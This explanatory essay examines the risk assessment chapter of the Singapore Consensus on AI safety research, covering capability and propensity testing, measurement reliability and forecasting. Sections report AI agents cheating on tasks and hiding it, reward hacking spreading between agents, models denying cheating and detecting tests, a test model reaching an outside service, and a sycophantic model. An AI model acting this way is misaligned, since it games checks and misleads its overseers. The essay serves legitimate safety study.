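# Risk Assessment Research Priorities in the Singapore Consensus on AI Safety

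## What the Consensus is and what its risk assessment chapter asks for

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is an agenda for technical research on AI safety. Academics, company researchers and staff of government institutes drew it up around a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. It came out on 8 May with a short notice from Singapore's AI safety institute, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A revised edition followed in July 2026. Both editions open with a chapter on risk assessment, which means working out how severe and how likely a potential harm is to decide what to do about it. Later chapters cover building trustworthy systems and controlling them once people are using them.

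### Who wrote it and how

The text began as a consultation draft by a planning committee of eight: Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, the Quebec AI institute; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley; Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University; Max Tegmark of MIT; and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs and 33 governments back. It also used about a dozen existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

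The committee sent the draft to everyone attending the conference, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it over several rounds in response to written and in-person comments. The contributors are an unusual mix, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI alongside people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the EU AI Office and the safety institutes of the UK, Japan, Korea and Singapore. They all took part as individuals, so their contributions do not commit their organizations or governments to anything.

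Officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, whose staff helped coordinate the writing of the Consensus, explain its purpose in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They want a practical agenda that countries and companies can share, and they call the Consensus a living document that will change as the technology does.

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. This includes chatbots and software agents but not self-driving cars. AI policy research is out of scope, although the Consensus states that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

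### From a test score to a decision

Risk assessment comes first because other decisions depend on it. The EU's AI Act and the companies' own published commitments require developers to assess risks, and developers then decide what to build and release partly on the results. In the process Song and colleagues describe, somebody tests a system, and the result serves as a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity used as a proxy for a level of risk. The developer then compares the indicator with a risk threshold, the level at which a specified action becomes mandatory, such as adding safeguards or holding back the release.

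The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a system that can substantially help people carry out cyberattacks, which may count as an unacceptable risk. It doesn't develop the example further, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a developer has a model try to break into 100 practice networks and uses the share it breaks into as the indicator. The developer has decided beforehand that a model which breaks into more than half could run an attack for someone unable to run one alone. The model breaks into 60. Before releasing it, the developer must, for instance, train it to refuse such requests, set up monitoring for misuse and check that both work.

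Something close to this has since happened. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who wrote the 2026 edition, report that some developers can no longer use their own tests to rule out a "high" level of cyber risk, meaning that a model could automate an attack from end to end, or find and exploit weaknesses that matter in real operations. Developers of leading closed models, whose parameters stay on company servers, have given their models that designation and added safeguards. Under a cautious threshold, being unable to rule out the risk was enough to prompt these steps, and nobody had to prove that the models were dangerous.

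The same case shows a limit of the chain, which assumes that a developer can still act after crossing the threshold. A developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download loses most of that ability because users can remove the safeguards, so the whole chain has to be completed before release. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind closed ones.

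Neither edition sets a threshold. The 2025 edition lists developing "red lines" among the open problems, and the 2026 edition calls for practical thresholds that fit particular uses. According to both, even commercial rivals would benefit from sharing such thresholds. Agreeing on a threshold does not guarantee that it will hold. The 2026 edition notes that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after a threshold was crossed.

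### Three aims and seven subsections

The 2025 authors gave the chapter three aims. They wanted methods to measure the impact of AI systems, both today's and future ones. They wanted better metrology, the science of measurement, so that results would be precise and repeatable. And they wanted what they call enablers for third-party audits, meaning mostly secure infrastructure through which a body independent of the developer can examine a system without putting the developer's secrets at risk. Seven subsections fill this in:

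1. **Audit techniques and benchmarks:** better standard tests of what systems do, kept secure and up to date so that developers cannot game them.
2. **Downstream impact assessment and forecasting:** the effects of AI on society, from field tests now to structured estimates of harms that have not happened yet.
3. **Secure evaluation infrastructure:** ways for outsiders to test a model thoroughly while the developer's intellectual property stays safe.
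4. **System safety assessment:** the organisation and the setting around a model, including whether a worrying result reaches senior management.
5. **Metrology for AI risk assessment:** making the measurements themselves trustworthy.
6. **Dangerous capability and propensity assessment:** what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, and how often it does such things.
7. **Loss-of-control risk assessment:** the chance that advanced systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear way back.

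The revision came out of a second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. All eight members of the original committee stayed on, and six others joined them, including an official of Singapore's media authority and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The committee kept much of the old wording, including a cross-reference to section 1.6 in a chapter that now ends at 1.5.

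| Subsection in 2026 | What it takes over from 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 System evaluations | Audit techniques and benchmarks; dangerous capability and propensity assessment; some of metrology |
| 1.2 System safety assessment | System safety assessment |
| 1.3 Downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction | Downstream impact assessment and forecasting |
| 1.4 Loss-of-control risk assessment | Loss-of-control risk assessment |
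| 1.5 Secure evaluation infrastructure | Secure evaluation infrastructure |

Most of these changes only rearrange material, but metrology lost its subsection and is no longer among the stated aims, which are now measuring impact and enabling audits. Some of the metrology content remains under benchmarking, where Bengio and colleagues ask for better quality, documentation and reproducibility, and for smaller gaps between test results and real-world behaviour. The 2025 Consensus also called for quantitative risk assessment designed for AI, which it named an important open area. The new chapter has no counterpart to that call, and the 2026 Consensus gives no reason for the change.

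The chapter now opens with four developments of the preceding year and sets research priorities for each. The developments are stronger cyber capabilities, biological misuse risks that developers can no longer rule out, a surge in AI-made sexual abuse images, and psychological harm to vulnerable users. The chapter also has new passages on models that detect when someone is testing them and on estimating a model's worst possible behaviour. Societal resilience, which was a subsection on control in 2025, now has its own chapter.

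### What kind of consensus

The authors describe a process with no vote. The committee wrote a draft, the participants commented, and the committee revised it until it had what Song and colleagues call "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The organisers aim to demonstrate "substantial consensus" on which areas of research are important, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's web page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The agreement doesn't extend to vocabulary, and the 2025 authors say they make no claim for the definitions in their glossary over anyone else's.

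The priorities aren't ranked either, which is a little odd. The 2026 authors come closest when they single out research that recent events have made more pressing, but they don't put those items in order. In their conclusion they report a high level of agreement on priorities, then concede a few lines later that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the objectives. Most likely, the contributors agreed on what belongs on the list but not on what should come first. A newcomer can still learn from the list which problems people from rival companies and rival countries all call important, but it doesn't help a funder with money for only one project choose between, say, better measurement and better forecasting.

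A survey from the same month tried to answer the funder's question. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, point out that the Singapore Consensus and similar overviews do not rank research directions, and set out to do so. They divided the field into 105 research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did. Each rated an area from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning that solving it would significantly reduce the risk of harm on the scale of 100 deaths or $10 billion. They also rated tractability, meaning that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. These five areas came out on top, with the number of raters in brackets:

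| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
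| Tests for cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which gives some support to the risk assessment chapter's focus. The exact order means very little because four of the top five areas were rated by only three or four people each. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the first area had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, and they warn that they cannot tell whether respondents favoured their own fields. The survey is also not fully independent of the Consensus, because two of the research overviews used to compile its list of areas are among the Consensus's sources.

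Areas further down the ranking drew more responses, so their scores are easier to trust. Sixteen respondents rated work on detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities, which scored 18.59. "Evaluation methodology and metrics", the closest match to metrology, averaged 4.14 for importance (14 ratings) and 4.20 for tractability (15 ratings), with the second-lowest spread of opinion in the survey. The surveyed experts therefore agreed unusually well on the topic that the 2026 authors demoted, and they thought that a modest sum would advance it.

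Ranking also separates important problems that are easy to address from important ones that are hard to address, which an unranked list cannot do. Respondents gave access control for AI models 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) found a similar split when more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities in AI security. A national deterrence strategy ranked first for importance but outside the top six for cost-effectiveness. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance. However, the people who produce a ranking may have a stake in its results. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could expand its market.

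### Criticism of the scope

Criticism of the Consensus by name is hard to find, and existing criticism addresses the field it represents. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that AI safety has defined harm in a way that leaves out racism, particularly anti-Black racism. They observe that most of the frameworks in which leading developers set their thresholds contain no trigger for discriminatory harm, with NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. This gap affects the chain from indicator to decision, because without a threshold, even a well-measured harm does not oblige anyone to act.

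Silva and Oduro support the wider claim with a count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race. Direct harm to society is mentioned in 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers. Part of this contrast comes from the method. Silva and Oduro had a language model sort each paper into exactly one category and defined safety around misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so a paper mainly about discrimination would be classed as ethics even if its authors called it safety research. The point about thresholds doesn't depend on the count.

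Silva and Oduro's criticism applies partly to the Consensus. Both editions list inequality, labour, privacy and mental health among the effects that researchers should study in the field, which is broader than the scope Silva and Oduro describe. But the list omits racial discrimination, and both editions use help with cyberattacks as their example of a threshold. In the closest thing to a reply, which predates the criticism, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they drafted in English, that parts of the world had no contributors, and that billions of people who use neither generative AI nor the internet have no part in the conversation.

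The Singapore Consensus also says openly that it leaves out policy. It declines to call scientific progress the main bottleneck, and it says that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. Better tests might have changed little in those cases, because the failure lay in companies' decisions about whether to act. What makes companies act is largely a question for policy research, which both editions exclude.

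## Testing what a system can do and tends to do, and measuring it reliably

The indicators that developers compare with thresholds come mostly from capability tests, which measure what a system can do, and propensity tests, which measure how often it does so and under what conditions. Song and colleagues called the science behind both "nascent" in 2025, and a year later Bengio and colleagues described it as still "not fully mature".

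### A capability test from start to finish

Testers start from a threat, meaning a specific account of who could do what harm with the model's help, such as a person with no training using it to break into a company's network. A claim like "the model is good at hacking" is too vague to test. Testers then turn the threat into tasks that are safe to run. For cyberattacks, they often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a deliberately weak computer system.

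In January 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reported a joint exercise that ran tests of this kind. The network, a group of government AI institutes, was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the UK, EU and Australian institutes gave two open models 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from the InterCode benchmark. The InterCode tasks turned out to be much easier.

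The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything the model can do. With too little elicitation, a dangerous model can look harmless. A bare chatbot cannot run a program, so the institutes gave each model a command line and a Python interpreter. They also allowed it ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Bengio and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as testing a "helpful-only" version of a model that lacks the usual refusals, or slightly altering the model's internal parameters.

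The institutes changed one setting at a time, and most changes had surprisingly little effect. Adding extra reasoning instructions or removing one of the tools made no significant difference. Doubling the token budget gained almost nothing, even though one model had run out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, because the model was spending its tokens unproductively. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, hurt one model's performance and did not affect the other's. The choice of benchmark had a far larger effect than any of these settings. Both models did poorly on Cybench, though, and a stronger model might make better use of a larger budget.

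Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because the model either produces the right string or doesn't. Advice on laboratory work has no such string, so an expert or another AI model has to grade it. Evaluators then have to infer the threat from the score. Failure on the tasks suggests that the model could not help an attacker much, but only if the testers did a good job of eliciting its abilities. Success on a practice system is also ambiguous, because usually nobody is defending it.

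### A propensity test, and why risk depends on both

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

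An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The 20 models' scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the models can cheat, so a capability test would show little difference between them, but how often they cheat differs by a factor of almost 80.

The average doesn't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. A developer could find and fix the first problem fairly easily, but the second could turn up in any task.

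A system's propensities also depend on its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A low cheating rate in an agent tested alone is therefore weak evidence that it will rarely cheat in a team.

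The harm a system does depends on both its capability (what it can do) and its propensity (what it tends to do). As a made-up example, suppose one agent attempts something harmful in 1% of its tasks and succeeds in 60% of those attempts, while another attempts it in 50% of its tasks and succeeds in 1% of those attempts. Over 10,000 tasks, the first would do harm about 60 times and the second about 50 times. A capability test would flag only the first agent, and a propensity test only the second.

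Deliberate misuse is slightly different because the user supplies the intention and the model only has to comply. Gray Swan also measures this, and found that a single attempt to bypass GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't quite independent, but this shows why a low propensity protects less well against a person who keeps trying than against an accident.

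### What a clean result rules out

Both editions state that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Part of the reason is that a limited number of trials can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent trials show no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without misbehaviour, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 events in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one event in a million uses would take about three million trials without misbehaviour.

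Even that bound assumes that the trials resemble real use. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. A million trials in plain English with no failures would have put the rate below three in a million without revealing this flaw.

Bengio and colleagues also note that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They give the example of OpenAI's tests in April 2025, which missed excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, meaning a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The 2026 paper calls this a "conservative" bias in testing. The term is confusing because these tests err towards underestimating risk, whereas a conservative estimate in safety engineering errs towards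 overestimating it.

The claim therefore holds if ruling out a behaviour means showing that it never happens, and better testing won't change that. But it's too strong as a claim about testing in general. A thousand clean runs are good evidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one use in 100 under the test conditions. Whether that is enough depends on how bad the behaviour is and how many people use the model.

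### Precision, repeatability and standardisation

The 2025 edition had a subsection on metrology, since dropped, in which Song and colleagues wrote that current measurements generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

Precision is the easiest of the three to quantify. In the earlier invented example, the developer's model broke into 60 of 100 practice networks, and the threshold was 50%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 9.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 50.4% and 69.6%. The low end of that range is just above the threshold.

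That formula treats the 100 networks as independent. Suppose instead that they come in 20 groups of five, the networks in each group share a kind of weakness, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. A model that gets into one network in a group will then tend to get into the others, so each extra network adds less information. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which is 3. The 100 networks therefore provide only about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the margin grows by a factor of √3, to about 17 points. The range becomes 43% to 77%, and the developer can no longer tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

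Song and colleagues argue that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. In the same example, to be confident that the true rate is below half, the developer needs a score of 40 or less if the networks are independent, but 33 or less if they are grouped.

Repeatability means that the same laboratory gets the same result when it runs the same test again. In the joint exercise, one model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. A single attempt at such a task gives little information about how often the model succeeds. Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts were about as good as ten.

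Reproducibility is a harder standard, because a different laboratory has to get the same result. The laboratories have to agree on what counts as a pass, which the other strand of the joint exercise tested. Institutes from nine jurisdictions (Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK) examined whether AI agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their runs, and human annotators graded the same runs.

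One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The better of the two agents had an average pass rate of about 46%, so a judge that disagrees with the humans on 15% of tasks could report anything from 31% to 61% for such an agent, depending on which way it errs. The judges were mostly too lenient, though in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the humans. In one task the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and both judges classed the request as benign.

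The human grades are also imperfect. Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes disagreed about the same run, and that some tasks raise questions with no obvious right answer, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it. The exercise is also weaker evidence about reproducibility in the strict sense than its size suggests, because Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone and the other institutes graded the results.

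The charge looks strongest on standardisation, for example in measuring how often models cheat on cyber tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, whereas Kouremetis's own study for the security company Dreadnode found a rate of 33%. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models. The three used different models, tasks and detection methods, so nobody can say how much of this hundredfold spread comes from the models themselves.

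As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose that every evaluation report state the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that link the result to a risk. Current practice falls short of this. The research group Epoch AI published a round of benchmark reviews in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that one benchmark was verified, three were flawed and four had too little information for a verdict.

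Evaluators have decent reasons to withhold some test details. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, and Song and colleagues warn that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive to share. But withholding either makes it harder for another laboratory to repeat the test, and neither edition explains how to settle this conflict between secrecy and repeatability.

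### Three ways a precise number can mislead

A test can give consistent results and still lack validity, which is how well it measures what it claims to measure. Song and colleagues found three forms of validity to be weak in existing benchmarks and audits.

Internal validity means that a score reflects real ability and not an artefact of the test. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cyber tasks and audited every run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs solved the task without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of the skill under test. A strict warning cut cheating from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, yet for four models a warning increased it. Audits are needed because models often don't admit to cheating when asked. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models in the UK institute's tests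 would not admit it. The institute checks its published capability results by hand, which is slow. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes a less laborious method: planting known shortcuts in the tasks so that software can record automatically when a model takes one.

Construct validity means that a test captures the abstract concept it is named after, such as deception or safety. The pass rates in the joint exercise were meant to measure how safely agents behave, and the larger model averaged about 46% against 23% for the smaller one. But on some harmless tasks an agent also failed if it could not use the tools, and agents made execution errors on about 30% of harmless tasks in English. Part of the smaller model's low "safety" score may therefore reflect poor tool use. This matters for forecasting because an agent that becomes more capable will score better on such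 a test even if it is no more cautious.

External validity means that test results carry over to the real world. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

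*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, scoring 65% on average. According to Mantell and Stewart, that round had only 11 tasks. A single task that one model does well and another fails outright would put their average scores about 9 points apart, so small gaps between models mean little.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark results differ from performance in real work: designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems rather than people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. A combined index also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it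 on software engineering.

A benchmark that overstates how well a model does real work may also overstate how much the model would help an attacker, while a test that fails to draw out the model's full abilities understates it. These two errors may not cancel out.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, threatens all three forms of validity because every inference from a test assumes that the model would behave the same way outside it. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, running more trials doesn't help, because the 3/n bound then applies only to its behaviour during tests.

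This has already undermined at least one assessment. The testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found that the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Testers rarely conclude this, and Apollo deserves credit for doing so. But the conclusion relied on what the model wrote, and Apollo would have had less reason for doubt if the model had recognised the test without mentioning it.

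Models that detect a test may behave better than they otherwise would, which makes results look too good, but they may also behave worse. In the joint exercise, annotators noticed at least seven English runs in which an agent seemed to realise that its surroundings were simulated. In some of these runs, the agent carried out the harmful task while cautioning against doing it in the real world. One agent made up a false identity for an official application and added a note about using such simulations responsibly. Those agents might have refused outside a test, in which case the test overstated the danger. Testers who detect awareness therefore know that a result is unreliable, but not whether it overstates or understates the danger.

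Bengio and colleagues suggest four remedies: removing the cues that reveal a test, designing evaluations that are harder to game, monitoring for suspicious behaviour during the evaluation, and building controls that future systems would find hard to evade. Removing cues is the most developed remedy. Seah and colleagues attribute much of the awareness they saw to crude simulated tools, such as a code search that did not accept the usual commands, and recommend making simulated tools match the real ones. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognise a well-designed test as a test.

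More realistic tests carry more risk, however. The institutes chose simulated tools so that an agent's mistakes could not affect anyone outside. 茄子 reports that a configuration error made the task impossible in one of the UK institute's cyber tests, and that the model kept looking for a solution until it ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute and set off a security alert. The incident did no damage, and the institute has since tightened the security of its test systems.

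## Estimating effects on the world and forecasting future risks

Even a perfect test of a model measures only what the model did. Harm comes later, when somebody acts on the output and succeeds, or when very many people change their behaviour a little. The chapter covers these later effects under "downstream impact".

In 2025, Song and colleagues called estimating AI's effects on the world and forecasting future risks very challenging. A year later, the revision added that current research greatly under-emphasises this work, but gave no figures. Costa's (2026) audit of the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, allows a rough check of that claim. Of the 71 quantitative measurements in the audit, 62 are benchmark results and 4 are field experiments. This imbalance is consistent with the claim, although the sample leans towards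 benchmarks because Costa chose the systems for a study of computing power and capability.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Researchers randomly assign participants to the two groups, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might all choose the AI, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of motivation.

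Researchers can express AI's effect on people's success rate as a difference or a ratio. If 1% of people succeed without AI and 3% with it, the difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If 40% succeed without it and 60% with it, the difference is 20 points but the ratio is only 1.5. The difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred people who try. The ratio is easier to apply to a setting with a different baseline success rate, though it may not stay the same there.

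Several problems can spoil such a trial even when the randomisation works. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists control groups that secretly use AI, participants who pass on what they have learned, and developers who update the model during the trial. There are also the older problems of small samples and volunteers who don't resemble the people of concern. The word "uplift" can also cause confusion, because OpenAI has used it to mean improvement from one model version to the next.

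The largest public trial of this kind in biology tested novices in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that simulate part of the work of making a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them used AI models and the internet, and 76 used the internet alone, as assigned. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

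Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access might therefore have cut the completion rate to about a quarter of the internet group's, or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they estimated about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. A modest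 benefit is the most likely interpretation, and a very large one is unlikely for these participants using these models.

Contamination was slight. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them changed no conclusion. The set of models changed when GPT-5 became available partway through the trial. The bigger doubt is whether the result generalizes to other users and models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. More practised users might have got more out of the same models, and anyone might get more out of the models of late 2026. The researchers warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

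The 2026 document cites this trial as an example of testing by AI labs, which is not quite right. Active Site ran it, and it was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. In one of the developers' own trials, cited by Song and colleagues, OpenAI tested whether models help people plan biological attacks, but a good plan on paper doesn't show that its author could carry it out. Anthropic published hands-on work in 2025, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues class it among studies with ten participants or fewer, a short duration, or both. In a trial with five people in each group, one extra success changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

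### Field experiments and usage data

Field experiments, which study people in their ordinary lives, can produce very different results from uplift studies, which give people a set task. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

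Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI is more persuasive than human experts in an arranged conversation, but people have to sit through the conversation first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to such conversations, probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies.

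That seems right for the average user and this one policy. Some participants may hardly ever have raised the subject, which makes the average realistic but does not show how the same chatbot would affect someone who talks politics with it every day. A one-point shift could also matter in a close vote if a single operator pushed a whole electorate in the same direction.

Usage data can reveal effects that researchers wouldn't have known to look for in experiments like these. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used software to group the posts into topics without specifying the topics in advance, and tracked how common each topic was. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it both began to rise just after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

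Dai and colleagues also designed an alarm that goes off when a topic grows well beyond its past level. It would have gone off by October 2024, whereas GPT-4o's behaviour reached wide public attention only in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. Dai and colleagues estimate that the alarm would have preceded press coverage by nearly six months.

The lead is real, but it overstates how well the method would have worked at the time, because Dai and colleagues designed it knowing there was something to find. A team monitoring Reddit in 2024 would probably have seen other topics grow too, and would have had to guess which ones mattered. Reddit users are also younger, more educated and more often male than the general public, and many of the posts described help rather than harm.

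Even so, evidence from the forum suggests that a small share of use can matter a great deal to the people concerned, which message counts would have hidden. OpenAI's figures put companionship and emotional matters at under 2% of ChatGPT messages, but when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30% of the forum's complaints about the change involved emotional engagement.

### The evidence dilemma and event trees

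If OpenAI had seen that alarm in October 2024, it would have had to choose between changing a popular product because of some forum posts and waiting for proof until people had come to harm. Both editions call this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while late ones may come after the damage.

The Singapore Consensus recommends borrowing methods from fields such as nuclear safety and aviation, where engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. Song and colleagues list scenario analysis, probabilistic risk assessment, structured expert judgement, systems thinking and causal maps such as event trees. The 2026 version repeats the recommendation without the list.

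An event tree splits a harm into steps and gives each step a probability, on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. Here is one for theft from a company's payment system, with invented numbers throughout:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of then reaching the payment system unnoticed | 10% | 15% |
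| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss a year | $10 million | $30 million |

AI doubles one probability and raises the other by half, so the expected loss triples. Suppose the uplift study behind the 3% estimate is consistent with anything from 1% to 6%. The expected loss could then be anywhere from $10 million, the same as without AI, to $60 million.

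The other inputs are also uncertain. Suppose the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per success could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all three erred the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of eight. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is about 2^√3, or 3.3. The $30 million estimate then becomes a range of roughly $9 million to $100 million. That range is too wide to set an insurance premium, but it may be narrow enough to decide whether a $5 million safeguard is worth buying.

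The tree also shows why waiting for thefts to occur is a poor way to detect a rise in risk. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. At 3% it is 46%. Even after the success rate has tripled, more than half of years would pass without a theft, so a year without one is weak evidence about whether AI has made things worse.

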